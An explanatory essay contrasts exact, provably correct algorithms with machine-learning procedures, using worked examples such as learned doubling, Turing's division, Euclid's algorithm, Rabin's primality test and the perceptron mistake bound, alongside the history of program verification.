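# Machine-learning algorithms as procedures for improving imprecise results, in contrast with classical exact algorithms

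## An exact program and a learned one for the same task

An algorithm is roughly a finite set of definite steps, like those of long division, for turning an input into an output, though philosophers of computing still argue over the exact definition. A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote out for its task beforehand, while a machine-learning program gets better at its task by working through examples. In *The Age of AI*, a book for the general public, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher (2021) write that classical algorithms "consist of steps for producing precise results", while machine-learning algorithms "consist of steps for improving upon imprecise results".

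The sentence is mostly right, but it doesn't make clear where the imprecision is. The easiest way to find out is to solve a very small task with both an exact program and a learned one.

### Doubling by rule

The task is to double a number, and the exact program has one line: given x, return x + x. The program is correct if it meets its specification, an exact statement of what the output must be for every permitted input. Here the specification might be to return 2x for every whole number x from minus one million to one million. The range is limited because many programs store whole numbers in a 32-bit format that cannot hold a value above 2,147,483,647, so doubling two billion would give a wrong answer. A correctness proof is a mathematical argument that the program meets its specification on every permitted input. In this case, x + x equals 2x for any number, and no sum in the permitted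 range is too large to store, so the program is correct for all 2,000,001 inputs and none of them needs to be tested.

Testing a program on sample inputs is a weaker check than proving it correct. Suppose a programmer who means to compute 2x types x × x by mistake. The inputs 0 and 2 still give the correct outputs, 0 and 4, so testing reveals the mistake only if someone tries another number. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, remarked that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never their absence. An attempt at a proof would have exposed the mistake at once, since x × x does not equal 2x for every x.

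### Doubling from examples

Now suppose the programmer does not know the rule and has only two measurements. An input of 1 gave an output of 2.1, and an input of 2 gave 3.8. The true rule is doubling, but measurement error made the first reading 0.1 too high and the second 0.2 too low.

The programmer guesses that the output is some fixed number times the input, y = wx. Here w is the model's only parameter, or adjustable number. A large language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of text, has billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?*. The programmer then chooses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. A common choice is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the model's outputs and the correct ones.

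L(w) = ½ [(w − 2.1)² + (2w − 3.8)²]

Start with w = 0, a model that answers 0 to everything. Its loss is 9.425. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of L at any w works out as 5w − 9.7, and a negative slope means that raising w will lower the loss. So the procedure multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from w:

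new w = w − 0.1 × (5w − 9.7)

At w = 0 the slope is −9.7, so w moves to 0.97. The slope there is −4.85, so w moves to 1.455. Training consists of repeating this step, which next moves w to 1.6975.

| Steps taken | w | Loss on the two examples | Answer for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.425 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.368 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 1.455 | 0.604 | 14.55 |
| 3 | 1.6975 | 0.163 | 16.975 |
| 4 | 1.81875 | 0.053 | 18.1875 |
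| 10 | 1.9381 | 0.016 | 19.381 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 1.94, so w gets arbitrarily close to 1.94 but never reaches it. An algorithm has to end, so training needs a stopping rule, such as a limit of ten steps. The resulting trained model is a function that multiplies its input by very nearly 1.94. For 10, which was in neither example, it returns about 19.4.

The learned model answers 19.4 for an input of 10, instead of 20, because the two measurements it was fitted to are noisy. Gradual training is not the cause. For a model this simple, a standard formula gives the best w directly, and it leads to the same answer. The formula divides the sum of each input times its output (9.7) by the sum of the squared inputs (5), which gives exactly 1.94. On these measurements, the true rule, w = 2, has a loss of 0.025, and the fitted rule, w = 1.94, has a loss of 0.016. Loss is the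 only measure the procedure uses, so the true rule counts as worse. From the sixth step on, the learned model has a lower loss than correct doubling.

Training can make a perfect program worse. If w starts at 2, the slope there is 0.3, so the first step takes w to 1.97 and the next to 1.955. "Improving upon imprecise results" therefore has to mean improving the score, which reflects how correct the answers are only as far as the examples are good. Even the score can get worse. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.1, w goes from 0 to 4.85, then to −2.425, then to 8.4875, and the loss grows every time.

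### Inputs outside the examples

Generalisation is how well a trained model does on inputs that were not among its training examples. It is the purpose of training, since the programmer already had the outputs for 1 and 2. A crude learner that stored those two examples in a table and looked them up would have zero loss but no answer for 10. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the similar example of a spam filter that memorises every unwanted message and recognises only exact copies.

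With a second parameter, y = wx + b, the model can pass through both measurements exactly, with w = 1.7 and b = 0.4. The loss is again zero, but the answer for 10 is now 17.4, a good deal worse than 19.4. The model used the extra parameter to fit the instrument's errors, which is called overfitting. The simpler model did better because the programmer had guessed the right shape, and that guess was knowledge that did not come from the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David argue that no learner succeeds without some such prior assumption.

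The programmer, who does not know the true rule, usually checks for this with a held-out test, which measures the trained model's error on examples kept out of training. Suppose a third measurement, with an input of 3 and an output of 6.1, was held out. The two-parameter model gives 5.5 there, a squared error of 0.36. The fitted rule y = 1.94x gives 5.82, an error of 0.078, and true doubling gives 6, an error of 0.01. This reverses the ranking on the training examples, which is the kind of problem the test is meant to detect.

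One held-out example is weak evidence, though. Had the instrument read 5.8 that time, y = 1.94x would have beaten true doubling again. A larger set of held-out examples reduces the effect of such luck, but only for inputs of the same kind. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning states the standard assumption that training and test data come independently from identical distributions. A hundred measurements between 1 and 3 would show the fitted rule missing by 0.06 to 0.18, but at an input of 1,000 it misses by 60.

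Training on the held-out example as well would leave the programmer with no measurement for checking the learned w. Here it would give the right answer by luck, because the best w for all three measurements is 28 ÷ 14, exactly 2. If the held-out reading had been 5.8, the best w would have been about 1.936.

### The procedure, the model and the grounds for trust

With the example worked through, it is easier to see that the sentence from *The Age of AI* covers three separate things.

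The training procedure consists of fixed steps, as definite as those of long division. Anyone who starts from the same examples, the same initial w and the same step size gets the same sequence of numbers. One can prove, for instance, that after ten steps w lies within 0.002 of 1.94. If a programmer gets the slope formula wrong, the mistake can be fixed like any other bug.

The trained model is a separate object from the training procedure. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe the output of a learning algorithm as usually "another computer program", and here that program is a single multiplication, as definite as x + x. Elsewhere in their book, Kissinger and his co-authors distinguish training from inference, the later stage in which the finished model is used to answer new questions. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the training code "influences the learning but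 does not go into the final product", whereas the weight values, or parameters, do. Researchers are still working out whether a trained network with billions of parameters should be called an algorithm, but it clearly computes a fixed function.

The main difference between the two programs is the reason for trusting their outputs. The reason is a proof from a specification for x + x, and a measurement on held-out examples for y = 1.94x. Approximation alone does not explain this difference. Anyone who knows that the goal is 2x can prove that the learned model is always off by exactly 3 per cent, and programmers have long proved such error bounds for approximate programs. The programmer with two measurements cannot do this because they have no 2x to compare the model with.

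The usual definitions reflect this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a definition of an algorithm as a procedure that ends with its goal accomplished. *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), uses Tom Mitchell's definition of learning, by which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, "as measured by P", improves with experience. P is whatever performance measure the designer picked, and the definition doesn't require the program ever to be right.

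Researchers have therefore come to justify machine-learning methods mainly by measuring their performance. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls benchmarks, the shared test sets used to score competing models, the "iron rule" of machine learning, because a new method is accepted largely for beating the best previous score. Hardt (2025) describes the standard complaint against benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which is that researchers who compete on one test set for years end up with models that exploit its quirks.

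Confusing the three things leads to mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo’s Telescope*, a review of the book, Rotenberg (2021) wrote that machines now produce results that people "cannot replicate or prove". The results do lack proof, but people can replicate them, since a fixed function gives the same output for the same input every time (unless its makers add a random draw, as they often do with language models). Getting 19.4 again does not show whether it is right.

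### When nobody can write the specification

In practice, nobody would learn doubling from noisy measurements, because its specification is known and the exact program is shorter, needs less computation and is provably correct. People give up exactness on many other tasks because those tasks have no specification to prove a program correct against.

Face recognition is the standard example of a task that is hard to specify exactly. To a computer, a small grey photograph, 100 dots by 100, is a list of ten thousand brightness values. A specification would have to state which of all possible lists show a face, and define "face" using only brightness values. People recognise faces effortlessly but cannot state such a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David say that our introspection about how we do such tasks, including driving and understanding speech, is not elaborate enough to yield a well-defined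 program.

Engineers who build software for cars have the same problem with pedestrians. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", but soon moves to "person" as closer to what the engineers mean, presumably because a car must also stop for somebody in a wheelchair. "Person" then has to be defined too. Breaking the concept into parts doesn't help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a rule in formal logic that identifies a pedestrian by leg, torso, arm and head, and objects that each of these is as impossible to specify as the pedestrian. The same paper does suggest a partial solution, a jointed wire-frame model of the body that a program can match against the pixels. This model captures some of what people mean by a pedestrian, though hardly all of it.

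So the examples replace the specification. A researcher who wants a face detector collects photographs, labels each one "face" or "not a face", chooses a network and a loss, and runs gradient descent much as above, but with a great many parameters in place of w. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, describes a network that might result. Its early layers respond to lines and curves, later ones respond to a dark circle inside a white one, as in an eye, and the last layer combines two eyes and a nose to estimate how likely the image is to show a face. Nobody wrote those rules down. Chollet and Allaire (2018) explain in *Deep Learning with R* that people put in rules and data to get answers in classical programming, but put in data and answers to get rules in machine learning.

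However, any fault in the examples becomes a fault in the specification. The 2021 white paper accepts this and calls for training sets to meet the requirements engineers place on a written specification, including correctness and completeness. The doubling program's training set fails by that standard because it contains the statement that twice 2 is 3.8. The result of 19.4 follows from treating such examples as correct.

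A program may be learned for reasons other than a missing specification. In chess or draughts, the rules and the meaning of a win are exact, but there are far too many lines of play for a programmer to write a rule for each. Spam changes from month to month, so a fixed filter goes out of date. These cases are less troublesome than those with no specification, because somebody can at least state what a right answer would be.

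With language models, this difficulty now affects almost everything people ask a computer to do. *Specifications* (2024) distinguishes a statement of what a task should accomplish from a way to verify that a solution accomplishes it. Doubling has both, but a request to a language model in ordinary English often has neither in exact form, so the user has to read the output and judge it.

One reply is that the learned part may not need a specification of its own. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) concede that it is hard to write a specification for the module of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and "perhaps even impossible" for some tasks. They propose to specify the whole car instead. "Keep at least this far from any object" is a precise requirement that does not mention pedestrians. This seems right, but the car still has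 to detect an object to keep away from it, so any proof about the car needs some assumption about how often, and how badly, the detector fails. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still gives the lack of specifications for learned modules as the reason the safety of such systems is hard to analyse. It adds that this also hurts everyday engineering, because programmers need a specification to write a simple test for a component or to build another on top of it.

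## 1936 to 1980: how exact and approximate programs came to be proved

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing published the founding paper of the theory of computation. It describes an imaginary machine that follows a list of instructions and writes its working on an endless tape. By 1947 he was designing a real computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He lectured on it to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, according to the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/1*.

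The lecture discusses a program that improves a rough answer, with a proved limit on its error, and a machine that changes its own instructions as it gains experience. According to Hodges in *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*, it was not published until 1986, so most people who later developed these ideas had probably not read it.

### Division by repeated correction

The ACE was to divide by means of a program instead of a special circuit. To find 1/a for some number a, Turing proposed to start from a guess u and repeat one step:

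new u = u + u × (1 − a × u)

Take a = 3 and a first guess of 0.3.

| Steps taken | u | 1 − 3u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.3333 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.33333333 | 0.00000001 |

The last column, 1 − au, measures how wrong the guess u is, since it is zero only when u is exactly 1/a. Each step squares this quantity. If we call it e, then au is 1 − e and the new guess is u(1 + e), so the new value of 1 − au is 1 − (1 − e)(1 + e), which is e². The guesses therefore converge to 1/a whenever e starts between −1 and 1, which is the condition Turing gave. A first guess of 1 doesn't meet this condition, because e starts at −2. It then becomes 4 and 16, and the guesses move away from 1/a, to −1 and then −5.

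Kissinger and his co-authors wrote that machine-learning algorithms consist of steps for improving upon imprecise results, and that description also fits Turing's division. Like the gradient descent that learned to double a number, Turing's program starts from a poor answer, corrects it repeatedly, and diverges if set up badly. But its correction comes from the definition of a reciprocal, whereas the correction in gradient descent came from two noisy measurements. One can therefore prove how close u is to 1/3. For the learned model, one could prove only how close it came to 1.94, the best fit to the examples.

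The program also needs a way to stop. Turing had it check e = 1 − au on every round and leave the loop once the value was small enough, for example below 2⁻³¹ (about half a billionth), like an aeroplane that circles an aerodrome and asks permission to land after each circle. The check also bounds the error, because u differs from 1/a by exactly e/a, and the machine can compute e without already having 1/a.

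Rounding makes proof harder in practice. The ACE was to hold numbers of 32 binary digits, so small errors would build up in long calculations. Turing said that a person doing sums by hand has some common sense about how accurate the result is, but with a machine "the bounds of error must be based on some proved inequalities". He considered a simpler method, running the job several times with random rounding to see how much the answers varied. He thought this left too much in doubt, wasted machine time and gave no help when the errors were too large.

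### A machine that changes its own instructions

Turing said that until then people had given computers only jobs they had thought out in detail. He asked his audience to imagine a machine whose starting instructions could occasionally modify themselves. In time, the instructions might change beyond recognition yet still produce the results the machine's makers wanted, perhaps much more efficiently. He compared the machine to a pupil who had learnt much from a master and added much more by his own work. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," he said, and he suggested chess as a place to begin. He warned that the ability to alter instructions provided only a mechanism for learning and "does not get us very far". Programs that learned board games followed in the 1950s.

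Turing expected such a machine to make mistakes, and he defended it against an objection from logic. Logicians had shown that for some formal systems no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built to do so must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician, the argument goes, would look for new methods and eventually find the answer. Turing replied that mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods, and that people forgive them for it. He thought the comparison was fair if the machine could also give an occasional wrong answer. He concluded that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent", but that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't expected to be infallible.

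Despite these theorems, a useful program need not make errors. They concern a question about infinitely many formulas, and many valuable questions are much easier. The theorems also allow for a program that never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none, such as one that searches for a proof and reports only when it finds one.

### Proving a loop correct

Turing's division works because of a fact about every round of the loop. The same method proves Euclid's algorithm, which is more than two thousand years old and finds the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. Divide the first number by the second and note the remainder. Then do the same with the second number and the remainder, and stop when the remainder is zero. For 1071 and 462:

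1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21, the last number used as a divisor.

The algorithm is correct because each step preserves the greatest common divisor. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides 147, because 147 is 1071 minus two 462s. Any number that divides both 462 and 147 also divides 1071, because 1071 is 147 plus two 462s. The pairs (1071, 462) and (462, 147) therefore have the same common divisors, and so the same greatest one. The same argument applies to every step for any pair of numbers. When the remainder reaches zero, the pair is (21, 0), and since every number divides 0, the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21.

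That shows the answer is right if the algorithm stops, and a separate argument shows that it does. A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so the second number in the pair keeps falling, here from 462 to 147 to 21 to 0. It must eventually reach zero because it is always a whole number. The first number in the pair falls by more than half every two steps, so two numbers below a million never need more than 40 divisions.

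According to Hodges's listing, Turing presented a proof of this sort for one of his own programs at a conference on 24 June 1949. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, dates the proof to 1948 and credits the mathematician John von Neumann with another such proof. McCarthy writes that both men used a method that Robert Floyd put into general form in 1967. Leroy (2021), in the Collège de France lecture *How can we reason about software?*, traces the method from Turing's proof through Floyd to Tony Hoare, who turned it into a small system of logic in 1969.

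### Hoare's notation

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P {Q} R to mean that if the statement P is true before program Q runs, then R is true when it finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition, and together they make up a specification. In this notation, the claim about Euclid's algorithm is:

a > 0 and b > 0 { x := a; y := b; while y ≠ 0 do (x, y) := (y, remainder of x ÷ y) } x = gcd(a, b)

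Hoare gave a rule for each way of building a program out of smaller pieces. The main one is the rule for loops. If a statement is true before the loop starts and each round keeps it true, it is still true when the loop ends, and at that point the loop's condition is false. For Euclid's algorithm, the preserved statement is gcd(x, y) = gcd(a, b). The loop ends when y is 0, so gcd(a, b) = gcd(x, 0) = x.

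Hoare's example program divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y. To divide 17 by 5, it starts with a remainder r of 17 and a quotient q of 0. The remainder goes to 12, 7 and 2 while the quotient goes to 1, 2 and 3. At every stage, 17 = r + 5 × q. The formal proof takes twelve lines, each of which applies a rule or relies on simple arithmetic.

If the same program divides 17 by 0, it subtracts 0 forever and never finishes. The theorem Hoare proved is still true, because P {Q} R covers only programs that finish. Hoare pointed out this limitation. To prove that the program finishes, the programmer has to add the precondition that y is greater than zero and argue separately that r keeps decreasing.

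Hoare also distinguished between numbers and what a computer stores. When adding 2 + 3, a computer that can hold only 0, 1, 2 and 3 might halt, return its largest number, 3, or wrap round to 1. Hoare listed nine laws of arithmetic that hold in all three cases, so a proof that uses only those laws is valid on any of these machines. A proof that relies on one particular way of handling oversized results must list it as an assumption.

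He hoped that people would eventually prove the program, the compiler (which translates it into machine instructions) and the hardware design correct. They could then predict a program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". He also thought proof would be worth the effort, since testing often took more than half the time spent on a programming project.

### What testing can show

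In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) used a calculation to argue that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A computer at his university had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but its users needed every possible product to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can establish the circuit's correctness without reasoning from how it is built.

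The remark does not apply to a program that accepts only a limited set of inputs, because trying them all amounts to a proof, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes. The doubling program of the previous section accepts only 2,000,001 inputs, and a modern computer could check all of them in well under a second.

Dijkstra recalled that he and his colleagues once built a version of the programming language ALGOL 60 in which the test "x = y" came out true even if x and y differed in the last stored digit. They meant to help programs like Turing's division, where rounding error may keep successive guesses from ever becoming exactly equal. But a = b and b = c then no longer implied a = c. The test turned out to be almost useless, and they quickly changed it back. He concluded that programmers can reason about inexact arithmetic only if somebody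 states which properties it still has.

### Approximate answers with proved limits

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proofs for programs that deliberately give up exactness, such as Michael Rabin's test for whether a large number is prime. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis explain in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that the exact methods of the time took enormous amounts of computing for very large numbers, while Rabin's test was fast and had an extremely small chance of error.

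To test an odd number N, the test halves N − 1 until the result is an odd number d. Each round then picks a random number a from 1 to N − 1 and finds the remainder when a to the power d is divided by N. It squares that remainder, divides by N again to get the next remainder, and continues until it has as many remainders as there were halvings, counting the first. If N is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is N − 1. If neither happens, N is certainly composite.

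For N = 9, halving 8 three times gives d = 1. Picking a = 2 gives the terms 2, 4 and 7. The first is not 1 and none is 8, so 9 is composite. Picking a = 8 gives 8 as the first term, so 9 passes the round although it is not prime. Only 1 and 8, a quarter of the eight possible picks, let 9 pass.

Rabin proved that an odd composite number passes one round of the test with probability at most a quarter. With a fresh random pick each time, it therefore passes k rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a trillion after 20 rounds. The bound holds even for a number that an adversary chose, because the probability comes from the program's own random picks. A held-out test of a learned model gives no such protection, because its result carries over only to inputs of the same kind as those tested.

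Nicos Christofides's method of 1976 for the travelling salesman problem has a different sort of guarantee. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Trying every order is hopeless even for 20 cities, which have about 60 million billion possible tours. Christofides's method returns a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, provided that a detour through another city is never shorter than the direct route. (Road distances satisfy this, but air fares often don't.)

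The proof compares the method's tour with the shortest tour without finding the shortest tour. The method first builds the shortest network of links that connects all the cities. This network is shorter than the shortest tour, since removing one leg from that tour would still leave the cities connected. Some cities in the network have an odd number of links, and the method joins these in pairs with the least total length. If the shortest tour skips all the other cities, its alternate legs give two ways of pairing the odd cities, and the shorter way is at most half the length of the tour. With the pairs added, every city has an even number of links, so one can travel along each link once and return to the start. Skipping cities already visited never lengthens the trip, so the method's tour is at most one and a half times as long as the shortest tour.

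If the method returns a trip of 150 kilometres, no trip shorter than 100 kilometres exists, although nobody knows the best one. This can be proved because "shortest" has an exact meaning. No comparable proof is available for a face detector that is right 98 per cent of the time on its test photographs, because nobody has an exact definition of a face.

### The objections of 1979 and 1988

Many people doubted that proofs would be any use for ordinary software. De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, retold it, used it and linked it to other work, rather than because somebody has written out a chain of formal steps. Even then errors survive, as in Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for eleven years. De Millo and colleagues said that proofs of programs are long, shallow and dull, so nobody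 will ever read them, and people cannot come to believe proofs that nobody reads.

Their other objections did not depend on the sociology of mathematics. Somebody has to turn an informal wish into a formal specification, and no formal proof can cover that step. Real specifications are also enormous. The payroll of the French national railways, they noted, used more than 3,000 rates of pay. Real programs also change all the time, and there is no reason to think that a proof would survive a change of even one line. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof, and they predicted that the message "VERIFIED" would never appear for real programs.

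Some practitioners were relieved. Pomerantz, a manager at an American services company, thanked the journal in *Letter to the Editor* (1979) for explaining why he should not look for formal proofs of his firm's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected in another *Letter to the Editor* (1979) the same month. He later commented that the paper made excellent observations but contrasted a sensible engineering approach that ignored proof with a view of proof that only its most naive supporters held, though he conceded that there were quite a few of those. At an online event in 2021, De Millo, Lipton and the moderator all agreed that the paper had stood the test of time, according to Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021).

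The best reply to the complaint about readers is that a proof of a program doesn't need human readers. A proof checker, itself a program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. People have to trust the checker, but its core can be small enough for many of them to study, and each use tests it again.

An operating system's kernel controls what every other program on a computer may do, so a fault in it can be very serious. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof, checked by the proof assistant Isabelle, that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel meet their specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, more than twenty for each line of code, though this is proportionally much shorter than the 1979 caricature. The prediction that "VERIFIED" would never appear was therefore wrong, at least for a small, stable program whose failure would be serious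 enough to justify the work. AI systems that write proofs are now reducing the work this takes. The trouble with specifications remains, because the proof shows only that the kernel does what its specification requires.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that deduction can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but cannot guarantee what a running program will do, because a running program is a physical process. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

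In an angry reply, *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that he was attacking a goal nobody in the field had. Fetzer answered that the goal appeared in the writings of Hoare and Dijkstra. He seems to be wrong about Dijkstra, who in his 1970 notes called hardware a "usually imperfect" model of the abstract machine and told programmers to state what they assume about it. He had a stronger case about Hoare, who wrote in 1969 of establishing the correctness of hardware with "mathematical certainty", though the same sentence makes an exception for the reliability of the electronics.

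Fetzer's basic point is correct, but it applies equally to an engineer's calculations for a bridge, which are still useful even though steel can rust. A proof about a program depends on assumptions about the machine. The seL4 team at first assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware all worked properly. The Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, showed how such assumptions can fail. They recover secret data from side effects inside the processor that its usual logical description omits, so a program can be correct by that description and still leak data.

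*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines the objections of 1979 and 1988 in one scheme. A proof shows that a program satisfies its written requirements under a model of the world, but it cannot show that the requirements match what people want or that the model matches the world. One of the paper's examples is a proof that data will survive a crash, which may assume that a disk has saved the data whenever it reports having done so.

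### Ordinary software

Most conventional software has no proof, and its makers release it once it passes their tests. Bowen's slides for a talk to BCS, the British computing society, describe formal methods, which include such proofs, as "still little used in practice" outside safety and security work. Even very thorough tests can miss bugs. The database program SQLite has millions of tests, as the blogger Keles notes, and researchers still find bugs in it.

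In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) wrote that his basic mistake had been to set proof against testing, when both are ways of gathering evidence. He had expected tests to become useless as programs grew, and had not seen that they also weed out careless programmers. He had also guessed that some disaster would persuade managers to adopt proof. But when a software fault destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, managers responded by testing more, on the reasonable grounds that a test of the faulty code would have caught the error. The industry finally became interested in proof because of hackers, who look for inputs that no tester would think of trying.

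Conventional software without a proof still has one advantage over a trained model, because somebody wrote its rules and can usually find the one that is wrong. But fixing it may not be simple. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that changing a single line can wreck a large program in ways nobody predicted. Programmers therefore rerun the old tests after each repair, but a new fault that those tests don't cover will still get through.

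## 1951 to 2001: learning machines and the first guarantees about their errors

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated that sixty people might need fifty years to write by hand a program that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. As a quicker method, he suggested writing a simple "child" program and then teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely.

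Turing noted that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, he wrote, the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also held that learned behaviour cannot be completely certain, because then nobody could unlearn it. This argument holds for a machine that goes on learning, but not for a model whose training has stopped, which returns the same answer to the same input every time, right or wrong.

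### Programs that learned from approval and from play

Anthony Oettinger, a new Harvard graduate spending a year at Cambridge, had Turing's paper by October 1951 and was soon writing learning programs for EDSAC, the university's computer. He described two the next year in *Programming a digital computer to learn*. One could learn only which shop sells a given article. The other took a number and returned another, and a person then gave it a third number to approve or disapprove of the response. Repeated approval built up what Oettinger called a habit, and habits faded over time. Random fluctuations made the program err occasionally, which was useful because a person can teach a new response only if the machine sometimes tries one. Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, quotes a letter in which Oettinger called the final version of his paper "somewhat pessimistic"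 and said he had hoped for better results.

Arthur Samuel of IBM got much further with checkers (draughts), in work he published in 1959. His program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and chose the move that led to the best score if the opponent also played well. The score was a sum of sixteen features of the position, each multiplied by a weight. The program learned by changing the weights and replacing weak features with others from a reserve list of 22.

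The only measure of a position's quality was the score that Samuel wanted to improve. He relied on the fact that a crude score matters less the further ahead the program searches. The program compared its earlier score for a position with the score from a deeper search one move later. If the later score was higher, the first had been too low, and the features that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight. Unlike Turing's division program, which could use the definition of a reciprocal, Samuel's program used one estimate to correct another.

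Samuel therefore fixed one feature, the advantage in pieces, by hand and did not let the program change it. He wrote that if this feature's sign were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose. He called the feature, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the task.

Samuel had no theorem about where the learning would end up. The program played against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game, and the copy took on the learner's weights whenever the learner won. After three losses the program set its largest weight to zero, a drastic and admittedly arbitrary way to escape from a set of weights that no small change could improve. Early versions oscillated because they compared scores calculated with different weights. Still, Samuel found that eight or ten hours of machine time were enough for the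 program to play better than he did. In the sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported great improvement but conceded that the program still could not outplay checker masters. According to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work left the false impression that checkers was a solved game, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

### The perceptron

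Samuel distinguished his method from general networks of simple units, which he thought were far from practical use. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had described such a network, the perceptron, in 1958, and it soon became the subject of one of the first theorems about a learning machine's mistakes.

A perceptron sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds the results, and the sign of the total is its answer. The learning rule has three cases:

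- If the answer is right, leave the weights alone.
- If the perceptron missed a positive example, add the input to the weights.
- If it missed a negative example, subtract the input from the weights.

Suppose the task is to recognise spam from two counts, the number of links in a message and the number of times it names one of the recipient's colleagues. The two examples are a spam message with counts (2, 1) and an ordinary one with counts (1, 3). The weights start at zero, and a score of exactly zero is treated as a mistake.

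| Message shown | Score | Answer | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (2, 1) | 0 | wrong | (2, 1) |
| Ordinary (1, 3) | 5 | wrong | (1, −2) |
| Spam (2, 1) | 0 | wrong | (3, −1) |
| Ordinary (1, 3) | 0 | wrong | (2, −4) |
| Spam (2, 1) | 0 | wrong | (4, −3) |
| Ordinary (1, 3) | −5 | right | (4, −3) |
| Spam (2, 1) | 5 | right | (4, −3) |

After five corrections, the perceptron classifies both messages correctly. Its weights make sense, since links count towards spam and familiar names count against it.

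In April 1962 the mathematician Albert Novikoff gave a short proof that the perceptron's corrections must end if some set of weights classifies every example correctly. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, remarked that earlier statements of the theorem had been so cloudy that "reasonable men" doubted it. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give the result in its usual modern form: the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, regardless of how many examples it sees or their order. Here R is the length of the longest input, treated as an arrow from the origin, and γ (gamma) is the margin, the distance from the best dividing line to the nearest example.

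The proof tracks the length of the weights w and the dot product of w with u, the ideal weights scaled to length 1. Each correction adds to w an example that lies at least γ on the correct side of the ideal line, so after M corrections the dot product is at least Mγ. The rule changes w only after a mistake, when the example points away from w or at right angles to it, so each correction adds at most R² to the squared length of w. After M corrections the length of w is therefore at most R√M. Because u has length 1, the dot product cannot exceed the length of w, so Mγ ≤ R√M, which rearranges to M ≤ (R/γ)².

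In the spam example, R² is 10 and the margin γ is 1, so the theorem's limit is ten mistakes. The perceptron made five. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100. Kakade's *Perceptron Lower Bound & The Winnow Algorithm* shows that no learner without a random element can guarantee fewer mistakes when each input has at least 100 numbers, because examples with this margin can always be constructed to make it err 100 times.

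The theorem limits how many mistakes a perceptron will make, but not when it will make them. If the limit is 100, a perceptron that has made 40 mistakes might go a million examples before the 41st. The limit on the total also limits the overall error rate, which over 10,000 examples can be at most 1 per cent.

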